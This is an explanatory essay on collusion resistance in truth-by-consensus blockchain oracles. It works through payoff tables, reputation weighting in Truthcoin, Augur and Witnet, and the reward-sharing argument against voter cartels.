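# Collusion Resistance in Truth-by-Consensus Oracles: The Double-Agent Incentive and Why Cartels Are Discouraged

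## Paying people to report facts that nobody checks

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in identical copies. A contract on a blockchain is a program that holds money and pays it out when some condition is met. The program can read only the ledger, so somebody has to report outside facts such as election results, rainfall or the price of wheat. A mechanism that supplies a contract with these facts is called an oracle, and whoever reports them decides where the money goes.

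Truth-by-consensus replaces a single trusted party with many voters who each report an answer. The mechanism takes the weighted majority answer as true and pays each voter according to how well she agreed with the others. Nobody checks the answer against the world, so the voters could agree on something false and collect the same pay.

### One bet, one reporter

Paul Sztorc, who designed an early oracle called Truthcoin, illustrates the difficulty with a bet in *The Oracle Problem* (2017). Arthur stakes £500 that Britain will vote to remain in the European Union, and Beatrix stakes £500 that it will leave. The £1,000 goes into a contract, which Sztorc calls a box. Leave wins, and the contract needs some way to get that result.

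The program can't look the result up itself, because every computer on the network must be able to verify the ledger's entire history at any time, down to the last byte. Rerunning a Google search can't verify what the search returned last year, because pages change, firms close, and results differ between countries. Caldarelli (2023), in *Before Ethereum. The Origin and Evolution of Blockchain Oracles*, found a similar worry in the emails of Satoshi Nakamoto, Bitcoin's pseudonymous inventor. Nakamoto worried that outside data could split the ledger into rival versions if it differed from one computer to the next.

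So Arthur and Beatrix bring in Charles. Any two of their three signatures now open the box, and if Arthur and Beatrix disagree, Charles breaks the tie. Mike Hearn, an early Bitcoin developer, had described this kind of arrangement in July 2011 and called it an "oracle". His example was a will, where a server that tracks deaths countersigns the grandson's claim to the money.

Arthur has lost the bet, but with Charles's signature he can still take the £1,000, and he will pay anything up to £1,000 to get that signature. Beatrix could outbid him, but she would then be paying for money she had already won. Sztorc concludes that, in general, whoever controls an oracle can steal at least as much as the money that depends on it. Hiring Charles moves the temptation from Arthur to Charles, and the temptation grows with the amount bet. If ten thousand people take each side at £500 apiece, the box holds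 £10 million, and Charles may be earning the same fee as before.

It helps if Charles is a professional with a reputation to lose. If he expects future fees worth £100,000 to him today, he has no reason to steal a box of £1,000. Sztorc objects that both amounts can change without warning. A market can become popular overnight, a rival reporter can undercut the fees, and Charles can fall ill or decide to retire. Adding more reporters also helps. Caldarelli describes Orisi, a 2014 project that spread the job over independent institutions so that someone would have to bribe more than half of them. But Bitcoin's signature scheme allowed at most 15 keys in one contract, some of which had to stay with the bettors, and the team eventually abandoned the project.

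### Schelling points and SchellingCoin

The proposal that took hold in 2014 lets a large, open crowd report and pays each voter for matching the rest. It rests on an observation by the economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) deals with people who want to coordinate but cannot talk. Schelling asked students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York the next day. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Students picked that spot because they expected other people to pick it, though meeting there brought no greater reward than meeting anywhere else. Such an answer is called a Schelling point.

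In the laboratory the effect is strong but rather fragile. Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points*, by the team behind the oracle Witnet, describes an experiment by Crawford and colleagues in which 90% of subjects chose the focal answer when every match paid the same $100, and markedly fewer did once the payoffs became unequal. Parravano and colleagues found that larger stakes improved coordination on the focal answer when payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal. This should worry anyone building an oracle, because people with money on the outcome have unequal payoffs by definition.

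Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, turned the idea into a protocol. Buterin (2014), in *SchellingCoin*, starts from two prisoners in separate rooms, who go free only if they pick the same number from this list: 14237, 59049, 76241, 81259, 90215, 100000, 132156, 157604. Picking at random, they match one time in eight. Most people pick 100000, so in practice they do much better. (Two number theorists might hesitate over 59049, which is three to the tenth power. What stands out depends on who is looking.)

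SchellingCoin replaces the list with a question, such as the price of ether, Ethereum's currency, in dollars. In one block of the ledger, every voter submits a sealed version of her price. In the next block she reveals the price, and the contract rejects it if it does not match the sealed version. The contract then sorts the valid prices and pays a fixed reward to every voter between the 25th and 75th percentiles. If eight voters report 197, 199, 200, 201, 202, 203, 205 and 260, the four from 200 to 203 collect the reward. The voter at 199 gets nothing, though she may have been honest, because the reward depends on a price's rank among the reports and not on its distance from the real price. When several voters report the same price, a scrambling step orders them effectively at random.

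Buterin expects the crowd to gather around the true price because truth is about the strongest Schelling point available. Police have relied on this for centuries by questioning suspects in separate rooms, since it is easy to match other people's stories by telling the truth and very hard to match them on any particular lie. The analogy is good, but it makes the protocol look more secure than it is. Unlike the suspects, voters on the internet can talk as much as they like, and the contract can't check the facts as a detective can by visiting the scene.

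Truth is also a focal point only when the question is precise. Buterin worried that voters with bets on the price would shade their reports slightly, staying within the range that earns a reward while moving the median in their favor, and that other voters would expect this and follow. He proposed specifying the exchange and the second at which the price is measured, or rounding the price to two significant digits. Truthcoin instead delays voting until the answer has had time to become common knowledge, and lets voters mark a question as unresolvable. Wording is still hard to get right when real money depends on it. Dina (2026), in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree*, describes a dispute on Polymarket, a prediction market (where people bet on events), over whether an interim agreement satisfied a contract that required "permanent" peace. A month later,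 Vigna (2026), in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines*, covered a lawsuit alleging that Polymarket's process for settling outcomes is open to manipulation.

### Two equilibria

*Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) sets two requirements for the payments. Voters must lose more by lying than they gain, and they must not lose money by running the oracle. A reward above the cost of looking up the fact meets the second requirement. The first is harder to meet, as a small payoff table shows. Buterin (2015), in *The P + epsilon Attack*, considers a yes-or-no question and a rule that pays a voter P if she sides with the majority and 0 otherwise.

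| | She votes for the true answer | She votes for the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Most others vote for the true answer** | P | 0 |
| **Most others vote for the false answer** | 0 | P |

Suppose there are 101 voters and P is £10. If the other hundred vote for the truth, our voter gets £10 by joining them and nothing by lying, so she stays, and so does everyone else. This is a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing her own choice while the others keep theirs. Now suppose the other hundred vote for the false answer. She gets £10 by joining them and nothing by telling the truth. Unanimous falsehood is a Nash equilibrium as well, and it pays exactly as much. A divided vote is never one, because anybody in the minority could switch sides and earn £10. (Strictly there is one more, in which everybody tosses a fair coin, but it collapses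 as soon as anybody leans one way.)

A dominant strategy is a stronger notion, a choice that pays a player at least as much as any alternative, whatever the others do, and in some cases more. Honest voting is not dominant here, since it earns nothing when the majority lies. Swapping "true" and "false" throughout the table leaves the payments unchanged, so the only incentive to vote truthfully comes from expecting other voters to do the same.

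Let q be the probability a voter assigns to the majority voting honestly. She expects qP from telling the truth and (1 − q)P from lying, so she tells the truth whenever q is above one half. The reward P cancels out, so doubling it doesn't change this threshold.

The size of the reward does matter once somebody offers money from outside. If a briber pays the voter an amount b for voting falsely, whatever the outcome, she stays honest only when q > 1/2 + b/(2P). With a reward P of £10, a bribe of £4 means that she must be more than 70% sure of an honest majority. Buterin's SchellingCoin article describes an entity with 1% of the votes that announces a false value and offers a bonus of 0.00001 "schells", the protocol's token, to anyone who votes for it. Buterin argues that in pure theory the false value becomes the better Schelling point and everybody moves to it, but he calls this absurd in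 practice. The inequality supports him, since with a reward of one schell the bonus raises the required confidence only from 0.5 to 0.500005. Bribes that are paid only if the false value loses are a much more serious problem. An entity with 49% of the votes also has more influence, because voters may follow it out of fear of ending up in the minority, and with more than half it sets the result alone. Buterin left open what happens between 1% and 49%.

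In the project summary in *Truthcoin*, Sztorc makes a stronger claim for his own design, promising a "unique Nash Equilibrium of unanimous honesty". The basic table has two unanimous equilibria, so if Truthcoin has only one, something Sztorc added to the table must have removed the other.

### Deposits, tokens and sealed votes

The simplest addition is a deposit that a voter loses, in whole or part, for voting with the minority. The zeros in the table become −D, where D is the sum she loses. The confidence she needs to refuse a bribe falls to 1/2 + b/(2(P + D)). With a £90 deposit, she needs 52% confidence to refuse a £4 bribe, down from 70%. Buterin credits Sztorc with a refinement in which the minority's loss grows as the vote gets closer, reaching the whole deposit near an even split. Without a bribe, though, the threshold stays at one half. An honest voter among liars loses her deposit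 too, so deposits strengthen whichever equilibrium the voters already expect.

If each account gets a vote, one person can open ten thousand accounts, a problem the SchellingCoin proposal leaves to some other system. Truthcoin counts coins instead of accounts. It has a fixed supply of VoteCoins, which carry voting weight, earn a share of the betting fees, and pass from voters who disagree with the consensus to voters who agree with it. Holders can also sell their coins, so a good voting record has a market price. That price can fail as a safeguard. Sztorc points out that if rivals can copy the service and compete its fees down to nothing, the coins become worthless and an attacker can buy them all. *Decentralized Prediction Market without Arbiters* (2017) notes that somebody has to sell or hand out the first coins, and neither Truthcoin nor its successor Augur decentralises that step.

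If voters can see earlier votes, the easiest strategy is to wait and copy them. Looking up a fact takes some effort and copying takes none, but both earn the same reward. Once enough voters copy, the first few votes settle the outcome, so a liar can control it by voting early.

Commit-reveal removes that option by keeping votes hidden until the deadline. Each voter first publishes a hash of her vote, a short string that is easy to compute from the vote but infeasible to reverse. After the deadline she publishes the vote itself, and anyone can recompute the hash to confirm that she has not changed it. SchellingCoin hashes the voter's address together with the price, so that nobody can copy another voter's hash and later present it as her own.

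A yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so anyone can compute the fingerprint of each and see which one matches a voter's. SchellingCoin as Buterin sketched it has this weakness because the address mixed into the fingerprint is public. So does the 2017 design for Witnet, which mixes the answer with the voter's public key and the latest block's hash. The usual fix is for each voter to add a random number and keep it secret until the opening. This stops voters from copying strangers, but two voters who want to agree can still tell each other what they will submit.

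### From Truthcoin to Witnet

According to Caldarelli, Sztorc worked out Truthcoin by the end of 2013, after the prediction market Intrade closed and he wanted one that nobody could shut down. He published the first whitepaper in early 2014. A later version, *Truthcoin Peer-to-Peer Oracle System and Prediction Marketplace* (Sztorc, 2015), describes the voters as "self-selected, anonymous, greedy users" whom the design should still lead to resolve bets honestly. Sztorc never launched Truthcoin. Buterin published SchellingCoin in March 2014 and, in *Ethereum and Oracles* (2014), calls Truthcoin an independently conceived alternative.

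*Augur* (Peterson, Krug and colleagues, 2015) brought the scheme to Ethereum. Voters stake a tradeable token called Reputation on the outcome they report, and the contract gives the stakes of those who contradict the consensus to those who agree with it. *Witnet* (Sánchez de Pedro, Levi and Cuende, November 2017) lists Truthcoin, Augur, SchellingCoin and Schelling's book among its influences. It replaces human voters with computers that fetch web pages automatically, so an owner who wants to lie has to tamper with the software first. A computer earns reputation by matching the majority and loses it by contradicting the majority.

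Sánchez de Pedro and colleagues write that the voters have divergent interests and strong incentives to tell the truth, which "guarantees that they will not collude". Nothing in the payoff table guarantees that. Voters who each earn £10 by reporting that Britain voted to leave would also each earn £10 if they all reported that it voted to remain, and Arthur would gladly pay them extra. Something other than these payoffs would have to stop them from agreeing on the false answer.

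## Weighting votes by reputation

Truthcoin, the first version of Augur and the 2017 design for Witnet all keep majority rule but weight each vote by the voter's reputation, a measure of what Sztorc calls "present and past conformity". They also judge each voter on her whole ballot at once. The designers hoped that the oracle could detect someone who lied about the British referendum from her answers to all the questions, even if the vote on that one was close.

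Sztorc worked out the arithmetic for weighting votes by reputation. Peterson and colleagues adopted it for Augur with one change, and Sánchez de Pedro and colleagues describe Witnet's algorithm as roughly the same.

### Six voters and four questions

PyPI's *pyconsensus*, a Python package that implements Truthcoin's mechanism, comes with a small example. Each row is a voter and each column a question, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. (The package treats two of the questions as numerical ranges, but the arithmetic is easier to follow if all four are yes-or-no.)

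| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Voter 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the true answers to four questions, Q1 to Q4, are yes, yes, no and no. Voters 1 and 3 get everything right. Voters 2 and 4 are honest but make one mistake each. Voters 5 and 6 have agreed to report the opposite of the truth on every question. A simple count gives the right answer on Q1 and Q4 by four votes to two, but Q2 and Q3 are tied at three each.

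Each of the six voters starts with one sixth of the total reputation. The first step is to average the answers to each question, weighted by reputation. If voter i has reputation rᵢ and gives answer xᵢⱼ to question j, the weighted average is mⱼ = Σᵢ rᵢxᵢⱼ, which comes to 0.667, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.333 for the four questions.

The second step is the weighted covariance of each pair of questions, which is positive if voters who say yes to one tend to say yes to the other and negative if they tend to say no. With reputations that add up to 1, the formula in Augur's paper becomes

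Cⱼₖ = Σᵢ rᵢ(xᵢⱼ − mⱼ)(xᵢₖ − mₖ) / (1 − Σᵢ rᵢ²).

| | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | 0.267 | 0.200 | −0.200 | −0.267 |
| Q2 | 0.200 | 0.300 | −0.100 | −0.200 |
| Q3 | −0.200 | −0.100 | 0.300 | 0.200 |
| Q4 | −0.267 | −0.200 | 0.200 | 0.267 |

The third step finds the main line of disagreement. Each voter can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per question. The first principal component is the direction in which the points spread out most, given by the eigenvector of the covariance table with the largest eigenvalue. Here it is (0.540, 0.457, −0.457, −0.540), and it accounts for 77% of the variation in the votes. Singular value decomposition (SVD) gets the same direction directly from the table of votes, which is why Sztorc and Witnet's designers use that name.

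Subtracting the averages from a voter's row, multiplying the results by the four coefficients and adding the products gives her position along this direction. Voters 1 and 3 are at 0.82, voters 2 and 4 at 0.36, and voters 5 and 6 at −1.18.

The mathematics so far doesn't determine which end of the line is the good one, so Truthcoin's code tries both. It measures every voter's distance from the bottom end, uses those distances as weights, and recomputes the four averages. Then it does the same from the top end and keeps whichever set of distances moves the averages less. In this example, the squared movements add up to 0.38 when the code measures from the liars' end and 0.79 when it measures from the other end, so it keeps the first set, which puts voters 5 and 6 at distance zero.

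A voter's share of the reward is her distance times her reputation, divided by the sum of that product over all voters. Multiplying by reputation means nobody gains by splitting her coins among several accounts. To smooth the change, the code sets new reputation to nine tenths of the old reputation plus one tenth of the latest reward share.

| | Distance | Share of the reward | Old reputation | New reputation |
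|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters 1 and 3 | 1.99 | 28.2% each | 16.7% each | 17.8% each |
| Voters 2 and 4 | 1.54 | 21.8% each | 16.7% each | 17.2% each |
| Voters 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 16.7% each | 15.0% each |

The last step computes the outcomes from the average votes, weighted by the new reputations. For Q1 through Q4, these averages are 0.700, 0.528, 0.472 and 0.300. Truthcoin leaves a question unresolved if its average is too close to one half. With a band from 0.45 to 0.55, Q1 resolves to yes, Q4 resolves to no, and Q2 and Q3 stay unresolved. The reweighting has broken the ties on Q2 and Q3 in the right direction, but not by enough to resolve them. If the next ballot produced the same six rows, their averages would move to 0.554 and 0.446, and all four questions would resolve correctly.

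### How much a liar loses

Voters 5 and 6 each lose a tenth of their reputation, the most anyone who votes can lose on one ballot. A voter who lies every time and always ranks at the bottom keeps 90% of her reputation after one ballot, 81% after two, and just under half after seven. Augur's 2015 design has a ballot every eight weeks by default, so at this rate a persistent liar would need about a year to lose half her weight.

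The loss also doesn't grow with the number of lies. Suppose everybody else submits identical ballots. If our voter differs from them on one question, that question is the only source of variation in the table, so she sits alone at the far end and loses a tenth of her reputation. The same happens if she differs on all forty questions. A voter who has decided to take a bribe on one question therefore loses no more reputation by selling her votes on the other thirty-nine.

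The score can also give a liar the largest reward when honest voters make mistakes. Suppose ten voters with equal reputation answer two questions. Three honest voters misread the first question, one voter lies on the second and is outvoted, and the other six get both right. Most of the disagreement is about the first question, so the main direction runs mostly along it, with the three who misread it at one end. The liar answered that question correctly, and her dissent doesn't overlap with theirs, so she lands at the opposite end, slightly beyond the six fully correct voters. Distances are measured from the three, so hers is the largest and she gets the largest reward. Her reputation rises from 10% to 10.7%, while the six fully correct voters rise to 10.4% and the three who misread the question drop to 9%.

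This happens because the score measures a voter's position along a line rather than their distance from the consensus, so someone can differ from the majority in a direction that the score counts as extra agreement. Peterson and colleagues changed this part of the method for a different reason, to make rewards and punishments more consistent between groups of questions. Augur's version adds up as many principal components as it takes to explain a fixed fraction of the variation. That could catch the liar, since the second component captures most of the disagreement over the second question. But an eigenvector multiplied by −1 is still an eigenvector, and Augur's formula doesn't specify the signs, which change the result when two components are added. With one choice, the liar and the careless voters lose weight and the six fully correct voters gain it. With the other, the liar gets a distance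 of zero, but the three careless voters collect the largest rewards and the six correct ones lose a little.

### The unique-equilibrium claim

Sztorc claims that this weighting "theoretically produces" a single, honest Nash equilibrium. For that, the calculation above would have to rule out unanimous lying.

The calculation doesn't use the true answers. In the example of six voters, suppose the true answers had been no, no, yes, yes. Voters 5 and 6 would then be the only two who told the truth about everything, but they would still lose a tenth of their reputation, and every other number would stay the same.

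Weight decides between the two ends of the line. Suppose a cartel holds a share w of the reputation and submits one ballot, and everybody else submits another. All the variation lies along the line between these two ballots, with one group at each end. Giving all the weight to the cartel moves the averages by a fraction 1 − w of the gap between the ballots, and giving it all to the others moves them by w. The code keeps the smaller movement, so the cartel's ballot becomes the standard once w exceeds one half. Sánchez de Pedro and colleagues write that the method detects coordination and drops it, but it only detects groups that vote alike, which can include honest voters who all looked up the same fact.

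The reweighting then strengthens the cartel. If the cartel starts with 51% of the reputation, the honest 49% lose a tenth of their remaining reputation on each ballot. The cartel reaches 55.9% after one ballot and 60.3% after two, without buying any coins.

Judging whole ballots gives voters more false answers to agree on than the payoff table did. A ballot of four yes-or-no questions has sixteen possible rows of answers. If everyone submits the same row, nobody gains or loses reputation, and anyone who deviates alone loses a tenth of theirs. All sixteen unanimous votes are therefore Nash equilibria, and only one is honest. Truthcoin also allows a third answer, for unresolvable questions, which raises the number of equilibria to 81.

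Sztorc may be using "theoretically" to make a weaker claim, that honesty is the only equilibrium people could find without talking to each other. That is plausible, and it's the Schelling argument again. But it concerns which equilibrium voters expect, and a cartel tries to change what they expect. Sztorc's other arguments deal with that attempt by claiming that honest voters earn more when the majority is thin, and that a recruit can promise to lie and then vote honestly.

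### Reputation for sale

In Truthcoin, the reputations in the last column of the worked example are VoteCoins, which their owners can sell. Bets are made in another coin, CashCoin, which is worth one bitcoin. Caldarelli (2023), in *From Reality Keys to Oraclize*, explains that Truthcoin's whitepaper calls the voters collectively a corporation because the reputation of the whole system matters more than that of any member. VoteCoins are in effect the corporation's shares, and the betting fees are its dividends.

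Sztorc lets people sell their reputation, even though the buyer may not deserve it, because he doubts professional reporters such as Charles, who could stop caring about future fees without warning. The price of a reputation share doesn't depend on any one owner's plans.

Suppose all VoteCoins together earn £100,000 a year in fees and sell for ten times that, or £1 million. A voter who owns 1% and plans to quit in a month will earn only about £83 more in fees. If she couldn't sell her reputation, she would risk only that £83 by lying. Because she can sell it, she has £10,000 to protect, and finishing at the bottom of the ballot would cost her £1,000 of that.

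This works against a lone liar, for whom the deposit D in the earlier payoff table is a tenth of the market value of her coins. It works less well once she expects most others to lie. A false outcome would drive away bettors and lower the price of VoteCoins, so voters as a group have a good reason not to lie. But the price gives a small holder no reason to vote honestly among liars, because she can't stop it from falling on her own and she would lose a tenth of her coins as well.

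Because VoteCoins can be sold, an attacker can also buy influence over the vote. Caldarelli notes that anyone who gets 51% of them can break Truthcoin, though the design assumes this is unlikely. As a last check, a week after a decision, miners, who run the computers that add blocks to the ledger, can veto the ballot. If more than half the blocks in the veto period carry a veto, voters must vote again on everything in the ballot. This gives the final say to a majority of miners, which also costs money to control.

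### Reputation that fades

Witnet's 2017 design also fixes the total amount of reputation, but the points stay with the public key (roughly, the account) that earned them, and the paper doesn't provide for selling them. The total is 2²⁵⁶, one point for every possible public key, and every key starts with a score of 1. At each step, honest voters gain the points taken from dishonest voters plus the points that everybody loses through a decay called demurrage.

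The decay takes place every epoch, a period of 90 seconds:

Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ × D^(log₁₀ Rₜ₋₁), with D = 0.99.

A score of 10 has a logarithm of 1 and loses 1% per epoch, while a score of 10,000 has a logarithm of 4 and loses 3.9%. A score of 1 has a logarithm of 0 and doesn't decay. Sánchez de Pedro and colleagues simulated voters who stop taking part altogether.

| Starting score | After 2.5 hours | After 5 hours | After 12.5 hours |
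|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.42 | 2.61 | 1.29 |
| 100 | 19.56 | 6.82 | 1.67 |
| 1,000 | 86.51 | 17.81 | 2.17 |
| 10,000 | 382.61 | 46.52 | 2.81 |

Taking logarithms of both sides shows that the logarithm of the score shrinks by about 0.44% per epoch, so the logarithm halves roughly every four hours. A score of 10,000 falls to 100 after about four hours, 10 after eight and 3 after twelve, so half a day of idleness wipes out almost any lead.

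The designers compare this decay with a wealth tax and intend it to keep reputation from concentrating among a few voters. It also makes reputation weak collateral. To hold a score of 10,000, a voter has to earn about 394 points every epoch just to replace the decay, so her whole score equals about 25 epochs of earnings, or 38 minutes. Losing it would set her back further than that, because the network assigns tasks in proportion to reputation and she would start again with fewer of them. Still, she has far less to lose than the holder of a share that capitalises ten years of fees. *Towards Trustworthy DeFi Oracles* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2022) describes a trade-off between the decay and the penalty for dissent. If the decay is too gentle, voters may sit out to avoid the risk of landing on the wrong side, and if the penalty is too small, voters lose little by lying.

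The decay rule also favours people who split their points across many accounts. One key with 10,000 points loses 394 in an epoch, while a hundred keys with 100 points each lose 199 in total, and ten thousand keys with one point each lose nothing. Under Truthcoin's rule, splitting a holding makes no difference.

The starting score is a bigger problem. Anybody can generate a new key for free, and under the Witnet paper's rules each one starts with a score of 1. An attacker who generates a million keys has a million points, while honest voters' points fade within hours if they stop working. Sánchez de Pedro and colleagues write that the fixed total makes Witnet immune to Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many, but the total stays fixed only because it includes a point for every key nobody has generated yet. A punished liar can also throw away her key and start again with a new one.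 Sztorc's slides call this "free resurrection" and list it as a basic problem of the internet.

Witnet also differs from Truthcoin in who votes. VoteCoin holders vote on every question in a ballot, but Witnet draws a small group at random for each task, with a chance proportional to reputation. Its designers suggest about six voters. Most cells of the table are therefore empty and must be filled before the averages and covariances can be computed. A small group also lets a minority cartel win sometimes. If a cartel holds 30% of the reputation and the six votes count equally, it gets four or more of the six places about 7% of the time. Its members can coordinate once they know they have been drawn, lie on that task, and vote honestly on all the others.

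### What became of the designs

Augur dropped the principal components before its launch on Ethereum in 2018. In the later version that Peterson and colleagues describe, whoever creates a market names a designated reporter, whose answer stands without a vote unless holders of REP, Augur's reputation token, dispute it. They do so by staking REP on a different outcome, in a bond that grows each round. Those who backed the wrong outcome lose their stake to those who backed the right one. A large enough dispute splits the whole system in two. Each market is now resolved separately, so there is no table of votes to decompose and nobody gets credit for agreeing about unrelated questions.

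Sztorc meant Truthcoin to run as a sidechain, a separate ledger whose coins people can exchange for bitcoin. By 2015 its software was almost complete, but the link to Bitcoin, which he was waiting for a company called Blockstream to build, was not. According to Caldarelli, he then turned to designing his own link, called Drivechain, and renamed the prediction market Hivemind. *Paul Sztorc* (2026), his speaker page for the Bitcoin 2026 conference, presents him as the founder of LayerTwo Labs and lists Drivechain and Truthcoin among his creations.

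Witnet first simplified its reputation system, dropping the decay formula by January 2020, and then moved away from it. The Witnet Foundation's *Witnet Community Q&A* (2020) explains that all points expire after a fixed number of epochs, so that no group can hoard enough of them to take over the network. In a discussion titled *RFC: Overhauling the reputation system*, a Witnet developer gave another reason for the short lifetime. If reputation lasted, outsiders could predict which nodes (the voters' computers) would get the next task, and the protocol is secure only if nobody can. Knowing the six voters in advance would make bribing them much easier. The short lifetime also meant that nodes repeatedly lost and regained reputation. Another participant calculated that the average node had re-entered the set of nodes with any reputation five times in two years.

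Witnet also adopted a rule that voters must put up collateral, which its list of improvement proposals marked as final as of 2024. In June 2023, *feat: initial draft for Proof-of-Stake in Witnet* (aesedepece, 2023) proposed choosing both block producers and voters by a single proof-of-stake rule, in which people qualify by locking up coins. By July 2026, Witnet listed its proof-of-stake algorithm as final too. A voter's chance of being chosen now depends on coins that anyone can buy, much as a voter's weight did in Truthcoin.

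## Competition among honest voters for a shared reward

Reputation weights don't distinguish a cartel from a crowd of honest voters, so Truthcoin's case against cartels has to rest on how the oracle divides its money. Sztorc argues that voters on the winning side compete with each other because each earns more when there are fewer of them, so an honest voter has no reason to help others organise.

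### Fixed rewards, shared pots and transfers

Whether voters compete depends on the payment rule. Under a fixed reward, like the P in the earlier payoff table, each majority voter gets the same sum regardless of the majority's size. With 100 voters and a reward of £1, the oracle pays out £100 if everybody agrees and £51 if only 51 do.

With a fixed pot, the oracle sets aside £100 for the question and the majority splits it equally. Each voter in the majority gets £1 if all 100 voters agree and £1.96 if only 51 do, so each additional member slightly reduces the others' pay.

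Sztorc's own rule adds a transfer from the minority to the majority. Buterin explains in an August 2015 post on the Ethereum Foundation's blog that the closer the vote, the more each majority voter receives, and that each minority voter loses the same amount from her deposit. If that amount is £10 in a 51–49 vote, the contract collects £490 from the losers and pays £510 to the winners, and betting fees cover the remaining £20. In a unanimous vote nobody loses a deposit, so the fees cover the whole reward.

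A simpler version keeps the competition and makes the arithmetic easy. A hundred voters with equal weight each put down a £10 deposit, and the oracle adds a pot of £100. Every minority voter loses her whole deposit, however close the vote, and the majority divides the pot and the lost deposits equally. If h voters are in the majority, each of them earns

100/h + 10(100 − h)/h = 1100/h − 10.

| Voters in the majority | Fixed reward of £1 | Fixed pot of £100 | Pot plus lost deposits |
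|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | £1.00 | £1.00 | £1.00 |
| 90 | £1.00 | £1.11 | £2.22 |
| 60 | £1.00 | £1.67 | £8.33 |
| 51 | £1.00 | £1.96 | £11.57 |

Most of the increase in the last column comes from the deposits. Under this rule, a lost deposit only moves from one voter to another, so the 100 voters together always gain £100, and nobody can earn more unless somebody else earns less.

### Who gains from a smaller majority

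Kauri quotes Truthcoin's conclusion that while more than half of the voters are honest, "each Voter wants to minimize the number of honest Voters", which discourages cartels and "voting pools". The argument assumes that the truth will win, that a voter's pay rises as the winning side shrinks, and that voters care about their pay. Under these assumptions, an honest voter in a group of 100 needs 50 others to vote with her and would like the remaining 49 to vote against her.

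This gives voters a good reason not to join a cartel that is going to lose, and not to give away their research. It is less effective against a pool whose organiser charges for the answers. Suppose 90 voters have the right answer and ten have the wrong one. If an honest voter corrects one of the ten, the majority grows to 91 and her own pay drops by 13p, from £2.22 to £2.09. The person she corrects goes from losing £10 to earning £2.09. She won't publish the answer for nothing, but she would sell it privately for anything over 13p, and he would pay up to £12.09. The other 89 honest voters, who have no say in the sale, bear nearly all of its cost.

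The rule also gives her no reason to expose a cartel that is going to lose. If 40 voters are about to lie, she and the other 59 honest voters will each earn £8.33, but if she persuades all 40 to vote honestly, she will earn £1.

### The same formula pays liars

If 51 voters agree to report the false answer and the other 49 report the truth, each liar earns £11.57 and each honest voter loses £10, because the formula doesn't depend on which answer is true. The members of a winning cartel also compete with each other. In a cartel of 60, each member earns £8.33 and would prefer nine of the others to vote honestly and lose their deposits.

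Voters compete inside any majority, honest or not. Sztorc can conclude that this competition favours the truth only because he assumes that most voters are honest, and a cartel tries to make that assumption false.

The assumption is least safe when voters have bets on the answer. Camera, Garratt and Monnet (2024), in *Truth by Consensus*, tested this on 120 students at Chapman University. Everyone in a group saw the same side of a coin and privately reported heads or tails, and the majority's report became the official result. In the first 16 rounds, the students only had to agree. Anyone who matched the majority in all 16 earned $6, and anyone else earned $1. Then each student received a label, heads or tails, which worked like a bet that paid $6 if the official result matched the label and $1 if it didn't. In the last set of rounds, a matching label paid $5 instead of $6, and anyone who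 reported with the majority earned an extra $1.

When most of a group stood to gain from misreporting the coin, the group's result was true between 0% and 25% of the time. The extra $1 for agreement led to more false reports and more false results. Students whose label matched the coin would otherwise have lost nothing by reporting honestly, but with the bonus they lost a dollar if the others outvoted them. Students who could gain only that dollar by joining the majority's lie did so about 60% of the time, and lying reached 80% where $5 was at stake.

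The experiment doesn't test Sztorc's rule directly, because the dollar was a fixed reward and honest students weren't competing for a shared pot. The rounds with the bonus also always came last, so some of the extra lying may be due to practice. But most students still followed the incentives, even though the sums were small.

Camera and colleagues also calculate how many incorruptible voters are needed for the true answer to win. If a share η of the voters would profit from the false answer, and a share τ of all voters tells the truth regardless, the false answer wins when τ < 1 − 1/(2η). Stopping it takes 17% of all voters telling the truth regardless if 60 of 100 have bet on the false answer, and 45% if 90 have.

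A majority can also be wrong without bets or collusion. In a16z crypto's *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Andrew Hall consider voters who must spend k to learn whether A or B is right. Without research, they believe A is right with probability q. If everyone else does the research, a voter who guesses A matches them with probability q, so research pays only if the reward is at least k/(1 − q). If research costs $11, the reward must be at least $27.50 when q is 0.6 and $220 when q is 0.95.

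Deposits increase the incentive to do research when a voter expects everyone else to find the truth. With the £100 pot and £10 deposits, such a voter facing a q of 0.95 will spend up to 55p on research, compared with only 5p without the deposit. But if she expects everyone else to guess A, research is a waste of money, and if she finds that the answer is B, she loses £10 by reporting it.

### Profiting from other people's mistakes

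Sztorc's 2017 slides state that bad voters, cartels and even monopolist voters can "each help (not hurt), up to a certain (high) point". In the slides' example, ten careless voters raise everyone else's pay from £1.00 to £2.22, and 40 raise it to £8.33. A failed attack therefore pays the voters who defeated it, which might attract more honest voters to the next question. The benefit ends near fifty wrong voters. When the number of honest voters falls from 51 to 49, each of them goes from earning £11.57 to losing £10.

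The rule fines an honest mistake the same as a bribed vote, and it probably has to. Buterin's essay *Coordination, Good and Bad* (2020) illustrates the general difficulty of telling collusion from independent choices with three sellers. Each would charge between $5 and $10 for a product if they set prices independently, and between $8 and $13 if they colluded, so a price of $8.75 is possible in either case. A false vote could likewise come from a cartel, a bad source or a badly worded question.

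Honest voters gain from other voters' errors of any kind, so they can also gain by causing them. Suppose a voter can start a rumour that either misleads exactly 49 people or spreads too far and gives the false answer a majority. She plans to vote honestly, so she earns £11.57 in the first case and loses £10 in the second, against £1 if she keeps quiet. The rumour is worth starting if the chance of it spreading too far is below 49%.

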